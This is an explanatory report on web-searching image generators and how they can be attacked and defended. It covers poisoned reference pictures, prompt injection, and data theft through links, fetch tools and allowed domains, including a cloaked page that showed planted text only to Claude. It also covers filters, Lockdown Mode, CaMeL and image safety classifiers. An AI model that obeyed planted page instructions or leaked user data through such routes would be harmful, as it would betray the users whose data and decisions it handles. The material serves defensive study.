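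Suitable training examples didn't exist, so the team used stronger models to produce them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote requests on about 20 subjects, from astronomy to celebrities and posters, and did the research for them, and Nano Banana Pro generated the images. About 17,000 of 30,000 examples passed an automated quality check. Of these, the team set aside 630 human-verified examples for a benchmark called KnowGen and divided the rest into training sets of about 10,000 and 6,000.

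The agent learned to imitate the 10,000 examples, then practised on the 6,000 through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. It made six attempts at each request, and GPT-4.1 gave each attempt two scores. The image reward rated the finished picture, and the text reward rated whether the rewritten prompt contained enough correct information to draw it. The total was

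R = 0.5 × R_image + 0.5 × R_text

Training favoured attempts that scored above the average for their group of six. Feng and colleagues added the text reward because a weak generator can ruin a picture even after perfect research, and training would then discourage that research.

A picture's KnowGen score is weighted 40% for visual correctness, 40% for the accuracy of any text in the picture, 10% for following the request and 10% for looking good. The table shows results with three image generators. Feng and colleagues did not retrain any of them. The last column covers only the science and knowledge prompts.

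| Image generator | Overall score alone | Overall score with Gen-Searcher | Text accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 14.98 | 31.52 | 0.34, then 17.18 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.01 | 47.29 | 26.19, then 43.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.38 | 53.30 | 49.32, then 49.32 |

Access to search accounted for about half of Qwen-Image's gain. An untrained agent that followed written instructions raised the score to 22.91, training the agent by imitation raised it to 28.15, and reinforcement learning added about three more points. Nano Banana Pro already had text search, and its small gain was almost entirely in visual correctness, which suggests the reference pictures helped.

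The comparison probably favors Nano Banana Pro, because GPT-4.1 judged every picture against one that Nano Banana Pro had drawn, but its text accuracy was still only about half of the maximum. KnowGen's requests are hard and newer generators have come out since, so a current product should draw a short timetable more accurately. Even so, one wrong digit can make someone miss a train.

Both rewards trained the agent to find correct information on the ordinary web. The training that Feng and colleagues describe doesn't include pages written to deceive the agent, so a high KnowGen score is no evidence that an agent would spot such a page.

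### ToolArtist: searching, drawing and reviewing in one model

Gen-Searcher's agent finishes its work before the drawing starts, so it can't correct a bad picture. *ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to both search and draw. The model is built on Emu3.5, which handles text and pictures as tokens in a single sequence. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, then searches for text, searches for pictures, or writes a detailed caption and draws from it. The drawing stays in its context, so the model can check it for anything missing, search again and redraw. It stops when it treats the latest picture as final.

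The team trained it on 7,132 examples from a stronger agent that used a separate image generator, after rewriting them as if one model had done everything. They then used reinforcement learning, again with one reward for the written description and one for the picture. They also penalized the model if it never drew anything, to keep it from searching indefinitely.

In one of their examples, the model turned a user's four-word request, "Thomas Edison's greatest invention", into a final caption of about 80 words. It first searched for text and found arguments for both the light bulb and the phonograph. It then searched for a portrait of Edison and pictures of each invention, and selected both inventions for the image. The caption used one retrieved picture as the reference for Edison's face and clothes, one for the phonograph and one for the bulb, and placed the scene in his laboratory in West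 Orange. It also specified a realistic historical photograph with an "authentic 1900s photo aesthetic".

The user had not asked for a photograph, let alone one that looked a century old. Someone who saw only the result could easily mistake it for an archive picture of Edison posing with his two best-known inventions. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The model filled in what the request left open, much as GPT-4 did when it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, but this time it used a real man's face from the web.

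ToolArtist scored 0.79 on WISE, a test of whether pictures reflect general knowledge, slightly above the 0.77 for Gen-Searcher with Qwen-Image. Its lead was clearer on a test with prompts about life in 244 countries and regions, which scores pictures out of 100 using checklists of expected details. ToolArtist scored 22.10 and Gen-Searcher scored 13.66. Google's original Nano Banana beat ToolArtist on both tests, with 0.89 and 29.67.

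The model's image search attached a summary of the source web page to each picture, and the model used these summaries to help choose its reference pictures. Without them, the WISE score fell from 0.79 to 0.61, and the score for biology fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A picture of a bird, for example, often doesn't show which species it is, so the model has to get the name from the page. This reliance means that whoever runs a page can influence how the model interprets the pictures on it.

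### Where the search goes wrong

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that searching for every request made many pictures worse, because the image generator copied irrelevant details and styles from the results. The open generators tested used everything they received as if it were correct and couldn't separate the useful parts of a reference from the rest. The paper also points out that a generator always produces an image, so it has no way to report that it lacks information about what something looks like.

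Their solution is an agent that decides whether to search, filters the results, and only then adds them to the prompt. They trained this agent together with the image generator, because a search that improves a weak generator's images can worsen those of a stronger one that can already draw the subject. The problems they describe all came from ordinary search results, not from an attacker.

Recent subjects are harder still. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the difficult requests are for things that appeared only days earlier, such as a football club's new kit or a car that has just gone on sale. Few pictures of the new thing exist, and search results mix it up with last season's kit or the previous model. The available pictures may also show it among many other objects, which the generator tends to copy.

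To measure this, Li and colleagues built Savanna, a benchmark of 500 requests based on news from July 2026. They kept a subject only if at least half of its first eight image results showed the wrong thing. They also limited searches to results dated no later than three days after the news, although undated pages could still appear. Three annotators checked that each request had exactly one correct answer.

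The best agent built on a leading general model, GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference picture for 51.5% of the requests. Commercial image generators with their own search did badly. The best of them, Nano Banana 2, scored 34.9 out of 100 for the finished picture, ahead of Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. The team chose these requests because they were confusing, so everyday failure rates should be much lower. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models.

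Li and colleagues then trained a small agent, Ranger-8B, to work in three stages. It first reads about the subject to learn what distinguishes it, then checks candidate pictures against those facts, their source pages and one another. Finally, it crops the chosen picture so that the generator receives only the right object. For a picture of a newly redesigned soft drink bottle, for instance, it learned from the official announcement that the bottle had a black cap, then cut the bottle out of a group photograph.

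Ranger-8B found a correct reference for 67.2% of the requests. It probably helped that its training requests came from the same automated process, though from earlier months. On KnowGen, it only narrowly beat Gen-Searcher, 27.75 to 26.35, when both used the same image generator.

A good image generator can't make up for bad research, and it will draw the wrong thing as skillfully as the right one. Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 with its own search and 58.9 with Ranger-8B's prompts and references, but only 31.6 with poor references from another agent.

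Comparing pictures with one another also has a weakness. Agreement between sources is useful evidence when they are independent, as most may be when nobody is trying to manipulate the results. But a marketing company like the one hired in the earlier test of AI search could put the same fake photograph in many posts, making it look as if several independent sources confirmed it.

### What changes for the strike poster

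Suppose the office manager now uses a generator that searches, and the search finds a page with a false time for the 8:10 train. The system writes that time into a prompt, which the manager sees only if the developer's application shows it to her. Otherwise, she sees only the sentence she typed and the finished poster, not the step that added a stranger's claim to her request.

She may not even be able to tell whether the agent searched. In the Gen-Searcher tests, the agent sometimes failed to produce a final prompt, for instance because it had collected too much material. The system then passed the user's original words to the image generator. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but on the morning of a strike it would produce a poster with unsourced times.

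An agent that searches the web before drawing can now give the image generator a picture it found, rather than just describing the picture as it would in a written answer. It might look for the transit operator's official notice to match its style and find a convincing fake. The poster could then copy the fake's appearance, and perhaps its times, even if the written research was sound and the fake contained no planted instructions.

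According to the Images 2.0 system card, a monitor checks all text and pictures that go into the image tool. Like OpenAI's earlier checks, it looks for breaches of the content rules, not for factual errors such as wrong train times.

Links to sources are easily lost when search results are turned into an image. When Gemini answers in text, Google returns the links as separate data, with numbers that mark where each supported passage begins and ends. In the documentation's example, one sentence about the Euro 2024 football final is linked to one source and the next sentence to two. An application can use these numbers to put a link beside each claim. The 8:10 on the poster is drawn in pixels and has no position in a text, so this method can't attach a source to it.

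Google describes visible sources as a way to build users' trust, and lists Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 among the models that support search. An application could show links next to the picture, but they wouldn't appear on the printed poster. The manager's colleagues could learn from a watermark that AI made the poster, but not where the times came from.

### One altered picture per question

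The closest experiment to a fake notice is *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether someone could change an AI system's answer by adding a single altered picture to the material it searches. The picture showed an ordinary scene with a detail changed to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. It contained no instructions to the AI. The researchers controlled no captions or other text, and they had no access to the workings of the systems they attacked.

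The systems answered questions that depend on what something looks like, such as whether a certain bird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide. In the main test, Liang and colleagues used 1,260 questions and added the altered pictures to collections of 30,000 general photographs. For each question, the system retrieved the best-matching picture and gave only that one to a model. An attack succeeded only if the system retrieved the altered picture and the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

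Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded between 40.16% and 65.40% of the time, depending on the model, the collection and the retrieval method. Unaltered pictures raised the models' average accuracy from 49.3%, when answering from memory, to 83.6%. But when a model had answered correctly from memory and then received the altered picture, it switched to the chosen wrong answer 62.4% of the time.

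The strike poster most closely resembles the changes to signs. Models that received a picture with a changed sign gave the wrong answer in 78.6% of cases, compared with 58.0% for pictures with a changed number of objects.

Simple checks caught few of the altered pictures. Software that looks for signs of image editing blocked 3.89% of a sample. Checks on automatically written captions blocked only 22.78%, because a short caption usually leaves out the altered detail. Giving the model three pictures instead of one lowered the share of wrong answers only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

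The set-up favoured the attacker in some respects. Liang and colleagues counted only altered pictures that had passed their own check, about 73% of those they tried to make. The same model ran that check and judged the answers. The altered pictures also faced less competition in a general collection of photographs than they would in a live image search, which may return many genuine pictures of a well-known subject, along with text that describes them.

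Vis-Poison tested models that answered questions in text and did not draw anything, so its success rates can't be applied to ChatGPT Images or Nano Banana. An image generator might copy the altered detail, blur it or leave it out. Savanna shows that wrong references lead to wrong pictures, but its wrong references turned up by accident. Together, the two studies make a planted reference picture a plausible threat to the strike poster, but they don't show how often the attack would work.

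A fake photograph of a station notice would reach the lobby only if it appeared in the image search, the agent selected it, and its false time was still legible in the redrawn image.

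## 2026: limits on what search may fetch and where data may go

Training and filters are meant to keep an agent from obeying planted instructions. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on ordinary software that restricts which pages a search can open and which servers a request can reach. These limits can prevent a theft even after the agent has obeyed an instruction. To steal the office manager's e-mail, for example, a thief has to get the text from the agent's context to a server the thief can read, and the limits can block that transfer. Most of them do little about a false train time, which does its damage as soon as it reaches the poster.

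### Why telling the model to keep a secret is not enough

The simplest way to protect a secret is to instruct the model not to reveal it. *The Framing Gap* (2026) measured how much this helps when an agent holds a secret, reads outside content and has tools that act on the outside world. Basic attacks never obtained the secret, with or without the instruction. When the text planted by the attacker read like part of the agent's task, attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the instruction and 38.1% without it, and the margins of error overlap. The instruction hardly mattered against these attacks, apparently because the agent took the attacker's text for part of its job.

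OpenAI drew a similar lesson from attacks on its own products. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that early attackers could just add a command to a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent attacks resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, the planted text looked like a routine work e-mail about a restructuring. It worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails.

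OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it caps the refunds. For an agent, OpenAI looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous when an attacker controls it. When an attacker steals data through web search, the hostile page is the source and the outgoing web request is the sink. Search has to read outside pages, so many of the new controls restrict the outgoing request.

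### How a link check keeps data from leaving

The remote-image leak of 2023 showed that a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Websites commonly record the full address of each request, so an attacker who runs one only has to read its logs.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites didn't fully protect users' data. Many reputable sites offer redirects, which forward a visitor to another site, so a link that starts at a trusted address can end at an attacker's server. Strict lists also produce many false alarms, and people learn to click through the warnings.

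OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index built by a crawler, a program that visits public pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or account, so an address in the index existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain that user's private data. The agent can open such an address automatically. If the address isn't in the index, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The same mechanism covers searches in deep research and page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

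The check limits what an address can reveal, but an address that passes may still lead to a page with false times or planted instructions. On the morning of a strike, the check may also make the agent skip the best source or interrupt the manager with a warning, because the index may not yet include the new address where the transit operator has just published its notice.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger, who had reported the remote-image leak to OpenAI, calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution, because small amounts of data can still leak. He complained in 2023 that OpenAI's rules were secret, and he welcomes its decision to publish the method. He also worries that OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features, which is reasonable because the company's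 Mac and iPhone apps once lacked it.

### Anthropic's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic's fetch tool, which retrieves the full text of a page, doesn't let Claude make up an address. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that come from the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, or earlier searches and fetches. This blocks the simplest form of data theft, in which an attacker plants an instruction for the model to attach private data to the attacker's address. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters.

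Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can limit the number of fetches, but there is no default limit. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes his first reaction to the tool, from September 2025. He thought the ban on invented addresses gave the most protection, but pointed out that developers often paste outside text into the user's message, which would allow the tool to fetch any address in that text.

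In July 2026, Willison described a different gap, which Ayush Paul had found in the Claude chat app. The app could remember details from past conversations, and its fetch tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. A hostile site could therefore supply the links and learn about the user from which ones the tool followed. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, although every request complied with the rule. His site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen it.

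Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages. As a result, Claude can't open the transit operator's home page and follow the link to the strike notice, so it needs a search that returns the notice directly.

### Lists of allowed and blocked sites

Developers can also choose which sites a search may use. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers the site's subdomains. In the documentation's example, a search about a diabetes drug allows five medical sites, including the World Health Organization's, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's tool has similar lists, which can also name one section of a site, but a request can't use both an allowlist and a blocklist.

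Blocking domains is weak protection against a determined attacker, who can register another one. An allowlist is much stronger. One containing only the transit operator's site would keep out rumours and planted comments from the rest of the web, so it is probably the best control in this section for the simple strike poster. However, the developer has to know the right sites in advance, and the poster would miss a replacement bus service that only the city council had announced.

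An older version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical. A person checking a domain list can therefore mistake someone else's domain, spelled with a Cyrillic "а", for a familiar one. Anthropic advises developers to use plain ASCII names (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) and to audit their lists regularly.

An allowed domain can also become an exit for stolen data. Willison had already raised this about the ready-made list for Codex, and his later posts describe several products in which researchers demonstrated it:

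| Product | When Willison reported it | Why the allowed domain was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Salesforce had let the domain expire, and researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | The default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Superhuman's e-mail assistant | January 2026 | A trusted Google domain also hosted forms that could store data for an attacker |
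| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Anthropic's own developer service accepted uploads to an attacker's account |

The software enforced each list as written. The mistake was treating a domain as safe because a reputable company owned it, or had once owned it, without checking whether a stranger could collect data there.

### Cached, indexed and live search in Codex

Live search contacts outside websites or search providers at the moment of the request, while cached search uses only copies of pages that the provider stored earlier. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* shows that the company added cached search to its coding agent as an option in January 2026, calling it "a safer alternative to live requests". Later that month, OpenAI turned on web search by default for Codex tasks on users' own computers, with cached search as the default mode.

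A cached search doesn't contact the attacker's site, so that site can't collect data from the request. The attacker also can't change the page at the last moment or tailor it to one visitor. But a stored copy can preserve an attack, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they checked archived pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the cache reduces exposure to planted instructions but that developers should still treat the results as untrusted.

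Codex switches to live search, the least restricted kind, by default when the user gives it full access to the computer. Users can also choose live search at other times. The default is hard to defend on security grounds, because an agent with full access can do the most damage if a page takes control of it. OpenAI labels the full-access setting as dangerous and doesn't recommend it, but a user who only wants fewer approval requests may not realise that it also changes search.

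On 22 June 2026, OpenAI added an indexed mode to Codex as a compromise between cached and live search. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex sends live queries and receives current results, but can open a page only if OpenAI's servers approve the address. As one reason for caution about live pages, Vaughan cites a May disclosure by the security company Cymulate that a crafted web page could make Codex run an attacker's code on Windows.

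| Mode | Queries | Pages | When Codex uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | None | None | When a user or organisation turns search off |
| Cached | Sent to OpenAI's stored index | Stored content only | By default |
| Indexed | Live | Only addresses that OpenAI's servers approve | When a user or organisation selects it |
| Live | Live | Any address, unless a domain list excludes it | On request, or by default with full access |

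Vaughan recommends indexed mode to developers who now switch between cached and live search. It should help them find information about a software update released yesterday, but he notes that the short extracts in search results can contain planted instructions. Users also can't add an address to the approved set. When making the strike poster, Codex might see an extract with this morning's times but be unable to open the notice and check which day they apply to.

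In its documentation, OpenAI promises only that cached search results come from an index, and it tells users not to trust them. He therefore overstates the safety of cached search when he says that OpenAI has sanitised the stored content.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the settings under which its staff run Codex, which allow only cached search. Commands that Codex runs can reach approved destinations, but unfamiliar domains require approval. A separate agent can grant that approval for low-risk actions, so the set-up still depends partly on a model's judgment.

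The cloud version of Codex also limits the data an attacker can steal. Developers can supply passwords and other secrets for the set-up stage, when Codex installs the software a task needs. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work, so a hostile page that the agent reads can't make it reveal them.

### Live search by default in the developer interface

Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's Responses API get live search unless they set `external_web_access` to `false`, which restricts the tool to cached content. The older preview version of the tool ignores this setting and always behaves as if live access were on. A developer who adds the setting to an old product could therefore wrongly believe that search is limited to cached content.

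The different defaults have a plausible rationale. Codex can run commands on a developer's computer, and programming documentation often stays useful for months, while many other products need search for today's news. But developers can connect an API agent to customer records or payments, and OpenAI can't assume they have all considered the risk. A cached default would prevent more accidents but lead to many complaints about old answers.

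Those complaints would have some basis. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a cached search setting for organisations that use ChatGPT. The cache may lack new or rarely visited pages, and pages that need a login, run scripts or block crawlers. OpenAI doesn't guarantee how soon it will refresh a page, and a result may not show when OpenAI stored it. For tasks that need the latest information, the company recommends live search or documents supplied by the user.

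Cached search is therefore a poor choice for the strike poster, because it might return an undated timetable from last month. The manager would do better to download the operator's notice herself and upload it, which removes the need for search and lets her see where the times come from.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

Lockdown Mode combines several limits in one ChatGPT setting. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 for its business, education and healthcare customers, and began offering it on personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they don't depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

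With the setting on, web browsing uses only cached content, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also turns off deep research and agent mode, in which it carries out tasks on websites by itself. It can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload files, and code written in its Canvas workspace can't use the network. These are considerable losses, since deep research and agent mode are two of the main reasons to give ChatGPT web access.

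In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still generate images but may not retrieve them from the web or display images in ordinary answers, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The distinction makes sense because only images from the web require a request to an outside server, and that request could carry private data.

The manager can therefore still make her poster in Lockdown Mode, using her uploaded logo and whatever timetable the cache contains. The setting protects her mailbox from theft through browsing, but if the cached page has a false time, or a planted instruction that changes the time, ChatGPT can still put the wrong time on the poster, and her colleagues could miss their train. OpenAI says that instructions in cached pages and uploaded files can affect an answer's accuracy.

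For connected apps on personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and any changes the apps would make, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't turn off every app, and administrators have to decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and, even with trusted ones, not to let ChatGPT write anything an attacker might be able to see. A read-only app is less likely to leak data, but it can still bring sensitive data into the conversation.

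Lockdown Mode also doesn't change memory or network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops every leak, because data could still get out through apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex whose risks existing safeguards don't fully address. The setting that gives Codex internet access, for example, carries the label and an explanation of what could go wrong. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges the feature's protections good enough for general use.

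A label doesn't restrict anything, so its value depends on how the user responds to it. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* adds that the company offers labelled features outside its standard representations and warranties. OpenAI is honest about an unsolved problem here, but these terms leave more of the risk with the customer, who usually knows much less about prompt injection than OpenAI does.

### Screening pages before the model reads them

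A developer who needs live pages can try to remove the dangerous ones first. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter between the search engine and the model. It examines the top 100 results, removes suspicious pages and passes on the ten highest-ranked pages that remain.

The filter combines three measurements of each page: *r*, how well it matches the query; *a*, how strongly it shows signs of manipulating the search ranking, such as repeated keywords; and *i*, how much its text resembles an instruction. The risk score is

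s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the training data determines *b* and the five weights β. The last two terms let signs of manipulation or instructions count differently on a page that matches the query closely. The filter removes a page if its score exceeds about 0.974. Zhou and colleagues chose that threshold to catch as many attack pages as possible while removing at most 0.5% of harmless results in a calibration set.

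They tested the filter on 300 queries and a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each query they made four attack pages: one with a title full of search terms, one that opened with a summary written for the query, one that copied most of a real abstract, and one with search terms in hidden fields. With BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, the attack page reached the top ten in 1,129 of 1,200 cases without the filter and 190 with it, a drop of about 83%. The drop was almost the same with two other ranking methods.

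Both kinds of evidence mattered. A filter that looked only for instructions left the rate at 0.42 on average. One that looked only for ranking tricks did as well as the full filter but made the ranking of ordinary results much worse. The full filter barely affected ranking quality but removed 0.59% to 0.65% of harmless results, slightly more than the target.

These results probably overstate how well the filter would work against a new attacker. Zhou and colleagues had used all four types of attack page during development, and the test changed the queries and planted instructions but not the basic construction of the pages. Nobody tried to design a page to get past the finished filter. Scientific abstracts are also far more uniform than web pages, where a legitimate travel notice may repeat place names many times and contain commands such as "use platform 4".

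The study also doesn't show that the filter prevents hijacking. In a follow-up with two small models, the filter removed the attack page in 83 of 104 cases. But the researchers couldn't confirm that either model had obeyed a planted instruction even without the filter, so they couldn't measure whether the filter made hijacking less frequent.

### Should an agent ever combine all three conditions?

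Security specialists disagree about whether training and layers of filters can make an agent safe enough to hold private data, read untrusted web pages and send information out in the same session. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents the case for training. Atlas's agent mode can view pages, click and type in the user's own browser, and much of its value comes from combining those abilities. OpenAI uses an automated attacker here too, so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. It also reports that the model refuses to hand over the data in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about, though OpenAI can't count successful thefts that nobody noticed.

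Willison argues that an agent should never combine all three conditions, because in security "99% is a failing grade". He was replying to an article in which the Economist urged AI developers to think like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they couldn't trust their iron. He accepts much of the comparison but rejects it for security, where attackers deliberately look for weak spots. He considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest condition to remove.

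Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must pass another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file as well as sending data.

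In the strike poster example, the rule would let the agent search the web and generate images without supervision as long as it had no access to the manager's mailbox. Once she connected her mailbox, someone would have to approve the searches. The rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It is less helpful for the many office tasks that need all three properties, because it then relies on approval from a person who may have stopped checking carefully after dozens of requests.

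The strongest reply from those who favour training and filters is that a hard limit can make an agent useless for the job, and people will switch off protections that get in their way. They also argue that hard limits fail in practice. Claude's fetch tool and the products in the table above all used fixed rules, and in each case researchers found a route that the rules permitted.

The strongest counterargument is that such gaps are easier to fix permanently. Anthropic closed the gap in its fetch tool by removing one ability, so even a persuasive page could no longer exploit it, whereas a model trained to resist one wording may still obey another. OpenAI concedes part of this argument. It says filters placed between an agent and the web usually miss well-developed attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

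Results from finished products are consistent with the view that controls around the model matter most, but they don't establish it. *The Framing Gap* reports that ChatGPT kept the secret in all 48 valid trials, while a model reached through the API leaked it up to 100% of the time. The study had no access to ChatGPT's internals and doesn't attribute the result to any particular protection. Also, 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%.

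*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes CaMeL, a system that tries to keep agents both safe and useful. One model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

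For the poster, the program might search for the timetable, extract the departure times and send them to the image tool. A hostile page couldn't add a step that opens the mailbox, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the page. If the program used the mailbox, the policy could keep emails out of search queries. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, while an agent without the defence completed 84%.

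That small loss seems worth accepting for a much stronger guarantee when an agent has access to valuable data. Writing policies for every tool is a greater burden. The design also suits tasks with predictable steps better than open-ended research, where the next search depends on what the last page said. CaMeL controls where a value may go but doesn't check whether it is true, so if the transit page gives the wrong time for the 8:10 train, CaMeL will still pass that time to the image tool.

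## 2026: checks on requests and generated pictures

Lockdown Mode and the link check control where an agent's data can go, but they don't examine the pictures it makes. Providers check those with safety classifiers, which are models trained to detect requests and pictures that break the provider's rules. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that about 99% of attempts to get forbidden pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 ended safely. Later that year, academics asked the same image model for false notices, news pages and phone alerts, and it drew most of them as requested. Both results can be true because OpenAI's checks screen for forbidden content, not false statements.

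### Three checks on one picture

OpenAI's Images 2.0 system card describes checks on the request, any pictures supplied with it, and the result. Suppose the office manager uploads her company's logo and asks for the strike poster. Classifiers check the request and block it if it breaks the rules. If it passes, a monitor checks all the text and pictures going into the image model, including the logo. The monitor also checks the finished poster before the manager sees it. If it flags a problem at either point, she gets no poster.

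The request check can stop a forbidden picture before the image model generates it, but it has to predict the picture from words. Only the final check examines the picture itself, which may include things nobody asked for, such as the public figures that appeared in OpenAI's early DALL·E 3 trial.

Uploaded pictures need their own check because the same instruction, such as changing a character's clothes, can be harmless for a cartoon but abusive for a photograph of a stranger. According to the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI now analyzes the uploaded picture and the instruction together to look for malicious edits.

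### Lower recall, equally safe results

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in instant mode, which generates a picture immediately, and in thinking mode, which can search the web first. All the test prompts tried to get a forbidden picture, so ordinary requests should produce one far less often. An automated grader assessed the pictures, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then measured recall, the share of rule-breaking pictures that its checks caught.

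| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
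| Safe results among all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Overall recall was 96.1% in instant mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode. The request check accounts for much of the drop, since it caught fewer than half of thinking mode's rule-breaking pictures. Yet about 99% of results were safe in both modes. If *v* is the share of generated pictures that break the rules and *r* is recall, then

share of unsafe pictures that get through = *v* × (1 − *r*)

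In instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%. In thinking mode it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%. Thinking mode broke the rules about a third as often, but the checks missed about three times the share of its rule-breaking pictures, so the two differences almost cancelled out.

OpenAI says it trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, which is why thinking mode broke the rules less often. *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro similarly changed risky prompts to make safer pictures, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or let a bad picture through. Even so, only 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results in the report's test were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's.

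OpenAI gives no reason for the lower recall. One plausible explanation is that thinking mode makes safe pictures from the most obviously bad requests, leaving a smaller group whose wording shows few signs of a problem. That would lower the request check's recall most, which fits the figures. Thinking mode's planning might also add forbidden details that the request never mentioned. The published results can't separate these explanations.

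The lower recall still matters. If the checks had caught 96.1% of the rule-breaking pictures made in thinking mode, they would have missed about 18 instead of 58. An attacker who gets past the model's own safeguards then only has to get past the checks, and on this evidence the checks are weaker in thinking mode, which can also bring in material from the web.

The results also depend on the grader, because any forbidden picture it missed counts as safe. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once in thinking mode, after the first run produced too few bad pictures to measure recall well. The 6,944 pictures therefore provide less information than pictures from 6,944 different prompts would. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap in recall this large.

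### Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September 2026, OpenAI published a system card that compares both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. All three received the same prompts, again written to produce forbidden pictures.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

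Sunburst let through a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but OpenAI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant, either overall or in any category. The new card's figure for Images 2.0 is about twice the April card's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The September card doesn't report recall, but dividing the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and shown shares gives rough estimates of 95% for Sunburst and 93% for the other two. These may be too high, because the checks may have blocked some requests that would have produced harmless pictures.

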